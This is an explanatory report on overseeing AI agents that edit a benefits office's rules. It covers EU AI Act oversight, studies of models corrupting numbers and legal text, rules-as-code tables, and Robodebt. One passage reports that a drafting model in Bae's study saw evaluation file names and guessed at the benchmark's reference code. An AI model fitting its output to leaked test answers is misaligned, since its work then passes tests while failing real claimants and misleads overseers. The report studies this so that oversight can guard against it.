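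None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office in the EU that starts using an eligibility system in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply, provided the design does not change significantly.

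### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendments did not change, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act includes a specific warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a machine gave it.

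These are powers to intervene, and the Act does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that changed the 14-day deadline by itself could therefore satisfy Article 14 if a supervisor could see and reverse the change, though by then some claimants might have received letters with the wrong date. Propose-only access is stricter than Article 14, so an office that wants it has to adopt it voluntarily.

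### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What it covers | What is fixed | What may change within stated bounds | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Orders sent through a broker's market access | The broker's checks, as far as customers are concerned | The customer's orders, up to the limits | The broker sets and changes the limits |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Algorithmic trading and clients' electronic access | The firm's limits, as far as clients are concerned | The algorithm's orders, up to the limits | A designated person for substantial updates; the risk function and a designated person for a blocked order |
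| FDA change control plan | Medical devices, with guidance for those using AI | The intended use, and anything else outside the plan, until a new submission | Changes that the plan lists and that pass its tests | The FDA, once for the whole plan |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | The purpose and compliance that the provider assessed | Changes that the provider determined in advance | The provider, or an outside assessor for some systems |

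### How far these laws reach an agent that edits policies

If the benefits office's agent proposed a 21-day deadline, none of these laws would determine who had to approve it. The trading and device rules apply only in their own fields. The AI Act would not settle the question even in the EU, because its rules on modification cover changes to an AI system, not to the office's policy.

The agent may not count as high-risk, because it answers questions and drafts letters while caseworkers decide the claims. The Act lets a provider classify a system as not high-risk if the system only does preparatory work for an assessment and poses no significant risk of harm, though the authorities can disagree. Schnurr sees a gap in how the Act's provision on changes of purpose applies to agents. The provision assumes that someone chose to use the system for high-risk decisions, but an agent connected to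 an organisation's systems may start contributing to such decisions without anyone making that choice.

An ordinary rule engine would probably fall outside the Act too, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined solely by people. If an agent wrote some of the rules, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied. Having a person approve every rule before it goes into the engine would at least make that argument harder.

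The trading rules are the best models for an office to copy. They govern who may change a limit, whether a person, a simple program or a language model tries to change it. For a statutory figure such as the income limit, the agent is like the broker's customer, who has to work within a number that someone else controls. For the office's own policies, the agent is more like a firm's algorithm, and the office can directly adopt the designated approver and the record of changes.

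The FDA's approach carries over only to rules with a result that software can measure. The director could decide in advance that the document deadline may rise from 14 days to at most 21 whenever a rule engine finds that more than a third of late documents arrived within a week of the deadline. The agent could then apply the increase without asking. This level, between propose-only and free, would save approvals. But a device's manufacturer can test each new version against known answers, such as which patients had an emergency, and no data set contains the correct number of days for a deadline. The director would also approve her own office's plan, with no outside regulator. If an office tries this at all, it should start with changes in the claimants' favour, since a deadline that is a week too long does less harm than one that is a week too short.

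The AI Act also covers changes to the agent itself, which the office might otherwise overlook. Schnurr's list of changes that may alter a system's risk includes new tools, revised instructions that unlock new abilities, and different arrangements for human oversight. Moving a rule from read-only to propose-only would alter the oversight arrangements, and replacing the underlying model could alter how the agent behaves under every listed rule. In a high-risk system, either change might call for a new assessment. An office outside the Act can still require a named approver and an entry in the record for both.

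## How often models alter numbers and legal text when they edit

Even when a firm lets only one person change a limit, the edit can accidentally alter something else. A clerk who types a new figure into a single field rarely causes this, but a language model may, depending on how it makes the edit. Suppose the director of the benefits office approves a change from 14 days to 21, and the AI agent makes it by writing out the whole policy page again. The model could then miscopy any other number on the page. Several research groups have measured how often models make such errors, which can happen without a deliberate shortcut or a planted instruction.

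### Ten edits, each followed by its reverse

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville describe DELEGATE-52, a test in which 19 models edited real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing thousands of those by hand would be very expensive, so the researchers paired every edit with its inverse. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. The same model, in a new session with no memory of the first, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error.

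Each pair counts as two interactions, and the researchers chained ten pairs, each starting from the output of the last. They did this in 310 work environments, each with a document of at most a few thousand words, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the model did not need. For every field, they wrote a program that extracts a document's contents and scores how much survived. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing it as 0.2 kg does not lower it at all.

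The table gives the average scores of the three best models and one older model. A large failure is a loss of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
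| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only field where most models (17 of the 19) were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 fields. Models generally did better on code and on repetitive, highly structured text than on ordinary prose, so a benefits office might expect fewer errors in a table of rates than in its written guidance.

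Models lost a larger share of longer documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of the content in documents of about 750 words but only 60% in documents ten times as long. When the researchers extended the chain to 100 interactions, all four models they tried kept losing content, though more slowly.

In the main test, the models had to write out complete files. When the researchers gave four OpenAI models a basic harness that could read files, write files and run code, all four did worse, by about 6 points on average. One reason is that they often didn't use code to search and replace, which would have let them edit a passage without reproducing the rest of the page. GPT-4.1 used code for 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%, and otherwise they mostly wrote out the files themselves.

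After the paper attracted a lot of discussion, the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking, and gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%. According to the note, production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and field-specific tools. That is plausible, but the note reports no measurements of such a system.

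### Newer models and other kinds of editing

Laban and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 released 16 months apart, which scored 14.7 and 71.5 respectively after 20 interactions. Newer models would probably do better still, and some related tests support this. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agents 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making one word bold or adding a chart with labels. To pass, an agent had to make the requested change without altering other specified things, such as the surrounding text or the number of paragraphs. Claude Opus 5 passed 87% of the tasks, compared with an average of 83% for three human participants. The other seven agents passed between 45% and 67%.

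An agent can fail a WordEval task by leaving out the requested change, without damaging anything. The checks cover only the properties that matter for each task, so they could miss an altered number elsewhere in the file. When one request contained several edits, the human average fell to 69% and Claude Opus 5 scored 84%.

Tasks with more steps or several files are harder. In Jiang, Cao and colleagues' *DocOps* (2026), the best system, GPT-5.5 in the coding harness Codex, passed 67% of 210 tasks on spreadsheets, Word files, slides and PDFs. One common failure was what the researchers call destructive editing, where an agent breaks a formula or turns a structured object into plain text. In a benefits spreadsheet, this could leave a total that looks right but no longer updates when a rate changes.

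DocOps also qualifies the finding about tools in DELEGATE-52. GPT-5.5 passed only 14% of the tasks with a fixed set of document functions. In Codex, where it could write and run its own programs, it passed 65% even without extra written guidance. The harness matters a great deal, so a poor result with one basic harness is weak evidence of how a model would do with a good one.

Results for plain copying are mixed. In a check of its own software, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that current models copied the numbers in a research paper's table without error and disagreed mainly about which rows to include. But *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced only 56% of contract passages exactly, against 97% of code passages. Two smaller commercial models scored 33% and 42% on contracts. A special copying method combined with extra training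 brought three small open models to between 91% and 99%, so the weakness seems fixable. Legal wording is closer to contracts than to a table of results, which is a reason to distrust a model's copy of a statute even if its numbers look reliable.

Models also change more than necessary when they fix errors. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) inserted small faults into working programs and compared the models' repairs with the smallest repair that would work. Some repairs passed all the tests but added behaviour that nobody had requested. Explicitly telling the models to preserve the rest of the code reduced these unnecessary changes. The benefits office could easily add the same instruction to its agent's prompt, but the instruction cannot block an error.

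### Statutes after an amendment

Legislatures usually change a law by passing another law that lists the changes, such as replacing "3,000" with "5,000" in a certain section. Somebody then has to apply the changes to the old text to produce the current version, a task lawyers call consolidation. It is a good test of editing because the instructions are precise and only one result is right.

Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, apply amendments to four German codes. Ignoring spacing, 50.3% of the 908 amended provisions matched the published version exactly. The researchers also tested 117 chains of amendments, averaging 2.8 each, in which each amendment built on the one before. Only 20.5% of the chains came out exactly right.

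Standard measures of textual similarity gave much higher scores, at 93% or more for single amendments. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the imperfect results as if they were law. In 36, the error changed the substance of a section, such as a threshold or an exception. Another 12 contained a major change or one that affected people's rights, such as swapping "may" for "must". Editing a few sentences at most would fix 78 of the results, but only if someone noticed the errors.

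The 50.3% partly reflects mistakes introduced when the researchers extracted the amendments from PDF files, especially in the Income Tax Act, where the exact match rate was only 30%. The researchers also had no official archive of old versions to compare with. A current frontier model working from clean files would probably do much better, and ordinary software might too. Prior and colleagues cite a Japanese system from 2008 that reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured files with sixteen text-matching patterns. A Greek system working from PDFs started at 37%.

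### Bills that cite the wrong law

It is easy to make a small error in a citation, and the error makes it point to a different law. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (Bansal, Jindal and Wang, 2026) tested this at Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher that converts state bills from PDF into structured text for lawyers. The structured text must mark the words a bill inserts or deletes and give each law it cites an official identifier. The researchers compared the output for 153 bills from Idaho and New Jersey with versions that an expert had corrected.

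The researchers ran three Claude models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 working alone scored 0.81 out of 1 on an overall measure of text, structure and amendments, but only 0.23 on giving citations the right identifier. The researchers left citations out of the overall measure because nearly perfect text would have hidden the failure. Opus's citation score rose to 0.94 in a harness with separate agents for each part of the job and a tool that looks up identifiers in an official source. In that harness, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.95 overall, well above Opus's overall score alone.

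The improvement came partly from no longer relying on the model for the identifier, which is also a reason to keep the income limit in a rule engine. Of the 167 outputs from the full system that contained citations, 32 still had at least one citation that was missing, unresolved or resolved to the wrong identifier. Most often, the system had handled most of the citations but left out a group of them without flagging the omission. The researchers scored the text before the review that the publisher's editors carry out ahead of publication.

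A mistake in a converted bill affects the people who rely on the converted version, though it does not change the law itself. For example, a benefits office might use that version to find out which section of its statute is about to change.

### The wrong version of a law

An agent can copy a rule exactly and still be wrong because the rule has changed. Suppose the legislature raises the income limit from $1,850 to $1,900 on 1 July, and in August a claimant appeals against a decision made in June. The correct figure for her appeal is probably $1,850, so an agent that quotes the current law would get it wrong. People also apply the wrong version of a rule. Prior and colleagues describe a German court that in 2019 banned evening matches at a football stadium under noise limits that a new regulation had replaced two years earlier.

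Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cited law that had since been amended or repealed. They then gave 13 models questions from real cases together with the correct section of the law, either as it stood on the day of the decision or as it stands now. In one case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law at the time did not list siblings as heirs. Parliament later added them, so a model given the current text awarded the sister the money.

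Giving the model the current text lowered scores by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10 across all questions on amended law. The loss was 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, and there was no loss on the 331 where only the wording had. If the section had been repealed and was missing from the current text, the loss was 0.79 points. Comparing only the section numbers cited by the model and the court missed the problem, because the section number was still right even though the text was wrong. The researchers supplied the outdated or premature text on purpose, so the experiment measures how much a wrong version lowers scores, not how often a model would choose one.

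Other studies address the choice between versions of a law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, summarises a French test in which a standard document search never found the correct version of a tax provision, and a Chinese test in which nine models strongly favoured the newer law. A case may need versions from different times, so choosing one date for every provision doesn't solve the problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) contains German test questions whose facts require an earlier version of at least one provision, while others may remain current.

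Bae's own study concerns Korean firms that count as small or medium-sized, which entitles them to tax and other benefits. Korea replaced its size thresholds in 2015, but a transitional provision, found in the addenda to the amending decree and not in the main text, let firms that qualified under the old rules keep their status until the end of March 2018. Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its answers with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports. For 2015 to 2017, its answers matched the companies' statements 83% to 86% of the time without the transitional provision and 89% to 90% with it. A person wrote this program, but an agent that reads only the main text would miss the same provision.

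Applying the 2025 thresholds to every year from 2015 to 2023 changed 407 of 11,691 firm-size decisions, or 3.5%. Yet the size test's agreement with the annual reports, measured without the program's other rules, rose slightly, from 85.3% to 85.8%. An auditor who looked only at the agreement rate would conclude that nothing was wrong.

Agents can also use the wrong year's figures, because governments publish annual figures in advance. The US tax authority issues next year's amounts in the autumn, so an agent that takes the latest document in December will use figures that do not apply yet. In Bae's comparison, applying the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more on half of the 2,000 simulated returns. Storing dates with each parameter addresses the problem if the agent looks up figures by date.

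### Why spot checks miss rare errors

About 80% of the total loss in DELEGATE-52, where the average loss was 25%, came from a few large failures, in which a pair of edits lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. Most pairs were nearly perfect. Large failures occurred within the first two interactions in 14% of GPT-5.4's runs, but by the twentieth in 55%. An office that tried the model on a single edit and its reverse would therefore see no large failure about six times out of seven, and might conclude that the model was safe.

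Small errors can be just as serious in exact text. If the benefits office's manual contains 400 rules and the agent accidentally changes the income limit in one of them from $1,850 to $1,580, the manual is still 99.75% correct. But the office would refuse support to every claimant who earns between those two figures until somebody noticed. An average is the wrong measure for a store of rules because the 399 correct rules don't make up for the wrong one.

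A supervisor who checks 20 of the 400 rules at random has a 5% chance of including the altered one. If three rules are wrong, the chance of including at least one is about 14%. Even if she checks an altered rule, she will probably miss the error unless she compares the rule with the statute, because $1,580 is a believable limit. Better models may make errors harder to spot, because a wrong digit is less noticeable than a missing paragraph. Laban and colleagues found that when weaker models damaged content, they mostly deleted it, while the strongest models mostly left it in place but got it wrong.

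Sampling works well for faults that are common and about equally serious, like spelling mistakes in letters. For a manual, software can compare the old file with the new one and list every difference. The supervisor then reads only the differences and can easily spot any she did not approve.

### What simulations cannot show

DELEGATE-52 probably overstates the damage an ordinary office would see. Its tasks restructure whole documents, while most changes to a manual affect a line or two. The errors may arise in the reverse step, which no office would normally ask for, and nobody in the test looks at the document between steps. But its documents are much shorter than a benefits manual, and the results were worse for longer ones.

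Tests closer to real use are rare and come from the companies concerned. Staff at Award-Wise replayed scripted conversations through the code of the company's working agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using saved supplier data. They reported in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) that accuracy fell as the tables grew but not as the conversations got longer. In DELEGATE-52, both mattered. The results may differ because answering questions about a table does not alter it, so errors need not build up.

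None of these studies counted how often an agent in a working office changed a rule without being asked, or how often staff caught the change before it affected anyone. The rates in the simulations depend on the model, the harness and the length of the document, so an office cannot infer its own rate from them. It can measure that rate by letting the agent edit a copy of the manual for a few weeks while software records every change outside the requested passage. A month without an error would be weak evidence against an error rate of one in a thousand edits, unless the agent had made several thousand edits.

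## Storing laws and numbers outside the model

An office can keep its laws and numbers in a separate store, outside its manuals, and have ordinary software apply them. A language model tidying a manual then cannot miscopy the income limit, because the limit is not there. The model gathers the facts the software needs and explains the result. Laws written as programs in this way are called rules as code.

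### From a claimant's facts to a decision letter

Suppose a woman applies to the benefits office in December 2026 and earned $1,880 that month. The office's staff have written the income rule as code, which refuses a claim if the monthly income is above the limit for that month. The code refers to the limit only by a parameter name. The dollar figures are in a dated table, which already includes an increase that the legislature has passed.

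| Parameter | Value | Applies from | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income limit | $1,850 | 1 January 2024 | Income Support Act, section 12 |
| Monthly income limit | $1,900 | 1 January 2027 | Amendment Act 2026, section 3 |
| Days to appeal | 30 | 1 July 2015 | Income Support Act, section 40 |

The AI agent asks the claimant for her payslips, reads them and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the month of the claim and her income in that month, but it does not decide the claim. The rule engine takes the form, compares her income of $1,880 with the December limit of $1,850 and returns a refusal, together with both figures and the table row it used. The agent explains the refusal in plain language. If she applies again in January with the same income, the engine uses the $1,900 row and she qualifies, without anyone having to change the system on New Year's Day. The agent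 could tell her this in December by having the engine run the same facts with a January date.

The decision letter takes its numbers from the same place. The agent leaves named gaps in the text for numbers such as the income limit and the appeal period, and the letter software fills them in. Because the agent never types the appeal period, it cannot turn 30 days into 20. It could still put the gap for the document deadline where the appeal period belongs. To prevent that, the office can use fixed wording for the outcome and the right to appeal, and let the agent write only the explanation. Software can also hold back any letter in which the agent has typed a dollar amount or a number of days itself.

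The form is the weak point. If the agent misreads $1,880 as $1,380, the engine will approve the claim, and its record of the calculation will look correct. The claimant or a caseworker should confirm the fields before the engine runs. This takes much less effort than checking a whole decision, because they can compare each field with a payslip.

### Rules that need judgement

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on pairing statutes with code, cites Australian commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code. A person still has to apply any provision that calls for judgement. The benefits office can code the income limit, but not its guidance on what counts as a good reason for late documents. When documents are late, the engine can only count the days and pass the file to a caseworker.

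A program that leaves out the judgement in a rule can get decisions wrong, as it did with German hospital rules. To perform certain complex operations, a hospital normally has to expect a minimum number of cases. A hospital below the threshold may still go ahead unless the health insurers refute its forecast on the ground of "justified substantial doubts". Bae compared a simple threshold program with 7,845 of these decisions. The program matched between 83% and 90% of the decisions, depending on which count of cases it used. A program that approved every hospital would have matched 92%, though it would have missed every refusal. Among hospitals below the threshold that had no formal exception, 34% received permission for 2021 and 68% for 2024, a change that the threshold alone could not have predicted.

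### How OpenFisca and PolicyEngine handle change

PolicyEngine, a program that calculates taxes and benefits, stores dated parameters separately from its formulas, as OpenFisca does. According to PolicyEngine's *Writing parameters*, a parameter's value at any moment is the last one set before then.

Some changes in the law require a new formula, not just a new number. In an example from OpenFisca's *Legislation evolutions*, a tax on salaries stops applying to the first 1,000 of a person's salary from 1 January 2017. Changing the rate can't express this, so the programmer adds a second formula labelled with its start date, and OpenFisca keeps using the old one for earlier months. The benefits office would need to do the same if the legislature decided to ignore the first $200 of earnings, because appeals against older decisions would still depend on the old calculation.

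The new formula in OpenFisca's example contains an error. It calculates the taxable part of the salary as the smaller of zero and the salary minus 1,000, when it should take the larger. At the 2017 rate of 30%, a person who earns 3,000 should pay 600, but the formula gives zero. For a person who earns 500, it gives a tax of minus 150. This is only sample code, but the error is easy to miss, and OpenFisca would run the formula as written. Checking one known case by hand would reveal the error.

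### Bringing a new law into the table

The office should update its figures only from what the official publisher has issued as law, because an agent that monitors the legislature's website might copy a figure from a bill that later changes. The start date may be in a different section from the figure, and a transitional provision may keep the old limit for some people, as one did for Korean firms in Bae's study.

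Someone then drafts the new row, with its value, start date and legal source. The agent can do this, as long as the draft goes into a separate file that the engine does not read. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, built a similar process for turning policy documents into structured rules. Their software looks for passages containing obligations, deadlines or thresholds, and a language model converts each passage into a record of who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. A second model call flags faults for repair, and a logic checker can look for rules that contradict each other. Each record keeps a reference to its source.

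In four documents, including the EU's AI Act and US health privacy rules, the process found between 55% and 76% of the passages in which human readers had identified rules. In a separate comparison of set-ups, the best one found 94%. The share evidently depends a lot on the set-up, and newer models may miss less, but a person still has to read the whole amending law to find what the draft left out.

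Simple software can reject a draft that lacks a date or a unit. In GETTSIM, a program for German taxes and transfers, every parameter must have a name, a description, a unit, a reference period, a type and at least one dated value. But GETTSIM's *GEP 3* warns that the automatic checks "cannot catch all inconsistencies". For example, they would accept an income limit mistyped as $1,090 instead of $1,900.

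The next step is to run the engine on cases whose answers the office already knows. The most useful cases are on either side of the limit and of the start date.

| Month of claim | Monthly income | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $1,850 | Qualifies |
| December 2026 | $1,880 | Refused |
| January 2027 | $1,880 | Qualifies |
| January 2027 | $1,900 | Qualifies |
| January 2027 | $1,901 | Refused |

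The case at exactly $1,900 would show whether someone had coded "at or above the limit" where the law has "above the limit". The office can also rerun last year's claims with the new table, and no result from before 1 January should change. If someone had typed 2026 instead of 2027 as the start year, a year of refusals between the two limits would turn into approvals, making the mistake obvious.

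The expected answers for testing an entry should come from someone other than its drafter. Bae had language models write the Korean rule on firm size as a program. Given exactly the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced programs that agreed with Bae's own version on 98.9% of cases, but they agreed with what the firms had stated in their annual reports on only 89.0%. Tests based on the drafter's reading of the law make the program look better than it is. For the benefits office, past appeal rulings and worked examples published by the legislature or a ministry are safer sources of expected answers.

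The drafting model should not have access to the expected answers either. Bae threw out a first round of results because names of the evaluation files had turned up in 33 of its 78 logs. In a later round, one response included the model's guesses about "the benchmark author's reference code". If a model fits a rule to the expected answers, the rule can pass every test and still fail on other cases.

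After the tests, a member of staff who did not prepare the entry compares it with the enacted text and signs it off. The comparison takes a minute for a new dollar figure, but other amendments need a lawyer. The Korean transitional provision can be read in two ways, and some firms' status after March 2018 depends on which reading is used. Bae found no official interpretation that settled which was correct. Where the readings gave different results, the firms' own statements matched one in 130 cases and the other in 59. An office coding such a provision must choose a reading, and the sign-off should record which one it chose and why, so that a court or a later colleague can find the choice.

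Finally, the office publishes a new version of the table, and the engine starts reading it. The office can do this weeks before the new limit applies, because the engine selects rows by date. Each decision record should include the version of the table used, so that if a row turns out to be wrong, the office can list everyone whose claim depended on it. Staff should correct such a row by adding a new version and keeping the old one, so that the office can still explain why it refused earlier claims.

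This path is for laws made outside the office. The same table can hold the office's own 14-day deadline, but changing that deadline starts with a proposal, and someone has to decide whether the new number is a good idea.

### What a rule engine adds to a good model

If a model could apply the written law reliably by itself, the office might not need an engine. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested eight models and an engine on this task. All three work for Aethis, which sells the engine. They wrote 225 cases under four sets of rules: two requirements for British citizenship, an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews, and an insurance policy for construction projects. Each model received the rules and the facts and had to decide whether the person qualified or the policy paid.

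The strongest models made no mistakes on the citizenship rules but had more trouble when exceptions had their own exceptions. Under the spacecraft law, crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours every time. Benefit rules often have the same structure, for example when pensioners are exempt from a condition unless they live with someone who works.

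The researchers repeated some of the tests a month later with the same prompt and harness.

| System | Rules | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Rule engine | Spacecraft | 68 of 68 | 68 of 68 |
| Rule engine | Insurance | 58 of 58 | 74 of 74 |

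The April insurance test included 16 extra cases. The models' names had not changed, and no one had announced a new version. In March, Opus had failed seven cases on all ten attempts at each, so its improvement was not luck, though Sonnet's loss of two cases may have been. The researchers attribute the shifts to unannounced updates, which is plausible. But a fault in their own test software had distorted one of their earlier results, and they withdrew another that they could not reproduce.

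When the researchers told Opus to consider each exemption separately, its wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but it also approved 20 people who did not qualify.

The engine's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers scored every answer against rules they had encoded themselves. Simpson and colleagues say they guarantee only that the engine runs the code correctly, not that the code is based on the right legal text or represents it accurately.

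A fairer test used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions written by other people. A language model read each text and extracted the facts, and the engine applied the rule. Together they got 900 of 949 cases right. Claude Opus 4.7 alone got 879, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 871 and GPT-5.4 got 595. GPT-5.4's low score was largely due to the prompt format. On one task, it got 83 of 154 cases right with worked examples in the prompt and 143 without them.

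The researchers picked three of the nine tasks because their rules combine several conditions, which suits an engine, and had seen the test cases for those three while preparing. On the six tasks they chose at random, the lead over the two Claude models was too small to rule out chance. Most of those six involve deciding whether a single clause covers something, so the answer depends almost entirely on how well the model reads.

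Consistency is a better reason for the benefits office to buy an engine than accuracy, where newer models will probably narrow the engine's lead further. The engine gives the same answer to the same facts in March and in April, and a caseworker can trace any refusal to a row in the table and a section of the Act.

### Robodebt, where the law stayed the same and the rule changed

An engine will apply a wrong rule just as consistently as a right one. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one for more than four years, using ordinary automation and no language model. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits from people who had reported too little income. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had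 reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that the report was right, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

A student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights from July to December, then go on benefits with no income and correctly report zero for every fortnight from January. The software would spread her $26,000 evenly over the year and treat her as having hidden $1,000 in each of those later fortnights. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, pointed out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls suspecting the method in 2017 and thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

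The Social Security Act required the agency to work out income by a method other than averaging, and nobody amended it. Comparing the 2014 and 2016 versions of the Act would not have explained why people suddenly owed money, because the change was in the software. The policy department had advised that averaging was unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

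By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The government abandoned averaging as the sole basis for debts after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process did not comply with the Act. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people.

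A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been flawed from the start, had broken the Act's rules for calculating income and had often produced wrong results. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the policy department in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. Technical controls alone would not have stopped Robodebt, because some of the people responsible for the checks were working around them.

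The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, and two apply directly to any office that writes its rules as code. Budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law. Where the government automates decisions, it should make the business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. An expert with Robodebt's formula and a copy of the Act could have found the conflict between them without seeing any claimant's file.

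The benefits office could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the regulation requires the office to average irregular earnings over the last three months, but a programmer uses twelve because the tax data arrive once a year. A man who earned $4,000 a month until the end of June, then lost his job, claims benefits in October. His three-month average is zero and his twelve-month average is $3,000, so the program refuses him, even though the regulation and every number in the parameter table are unchanged.

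A formula therefore needs the same protection as the figures, and a changed formula should go through the same tests and sign-off as a new law. The known cases should include people with uneven earnings, because a claimant with a steady wage gets the same result under both methods. If the code and the provision differ, the provision would keep its ordinary legal meaning under the pairing that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, and the code would have only the authority that the legislation gave it.

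### Outdated values

A value can also become wrong because nobody changes it. In OpenFisca's example, the latest tax rate is from 2017, and a request for January 2022 returns that rate without a warning. PolicyEngine also continues to apply the last value set. Carrying a value forward is usually right, because most laws stay in force until someone amends them. But the software cannot distinguish a rate that is still valid from one that somebody forgot to update.

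A "check by" date on each row solves most of this. If the income limit normally rises every January, its row can have a date of 31 January, after which the engine warns staff or stops deciding new claims until someone confirms the figure. The confirmation should go on record even when the number stays the same. Missing formulas need a similar warning, because OpenFisca returns a default value when no formula covers the date of a request, and a caseworker could mistake that value for a result.

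Another check is to run the same cases through an independent program. Bae recounts that when researchers compared Catala, a programming language designed for coding legislation, with the French government's family benefits simulator, the two matched, and the work also revealed a rule that OpenFisca had left out. The independent program may also have faults. Bae compared US tax results with TAXSIM, a long-established research calculator, but for 2023, a year outside its verified coverage, TAXSIM mixed 2022 and 2023 figures. A disagreement shows staff where to look, but they still have to read the statute to see which program is wrong.

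### Forgotten copies

The table only helps if every system and document takes its numbers from it. In most offices the income limit is also on the website, in a printed leaflet, in old letter templates, in a spreadsheet one caseworker made for herself, and perhaps in the agent's own instructions. On 1 January the engine switches to $1,900, but those copies still show the old limit. A man earning $1,880 who reads the old leaflet may never apply, and no check of the office's decisions would find him, because the office never made a decision about him.

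Searching every file for "1,850" after a change finds many copies of the limit, but it misses pictures, numbers written as words, and figures derived from the limit, such as an annual limit of $22,200. The office can catch more by setting the limit to an unlikely value, such as $1,873, in a test copy of its systems and then producing every letter, web page and calculation. Any output that still reflects $1,850 uses a separate copy of the limit. Staff can replace that copy with a link to the table, or at least list it for updating by hand.

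Decisions made after the change provide another check. In January some claimants will have incomes between $1,850 and $1,900, and nearly all of those who meet the other conditions should qualify. If the office keeps refusing them, a person or a program is still using the old limit.

The model's memory is also a copy, and the office cannot search or edit it. Language models retain many published figures from their training. When Bae gave Gemini 3.8 Flash no legal text, the programs it wrote contained the correct Korean revenue ceiling in 60% of cases. An agent that answers a claimant from memory may be right for years and then keep quoting $1,850 after the limit has risen. Telling the agent to look the figure up each time helps, and so does having the chat software fill in numbers as the letter software does. Staff can also ask the agent for the limit in several wordings on the first working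 day of January and compare its answers with the table.

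## Making a rule read-only in practice

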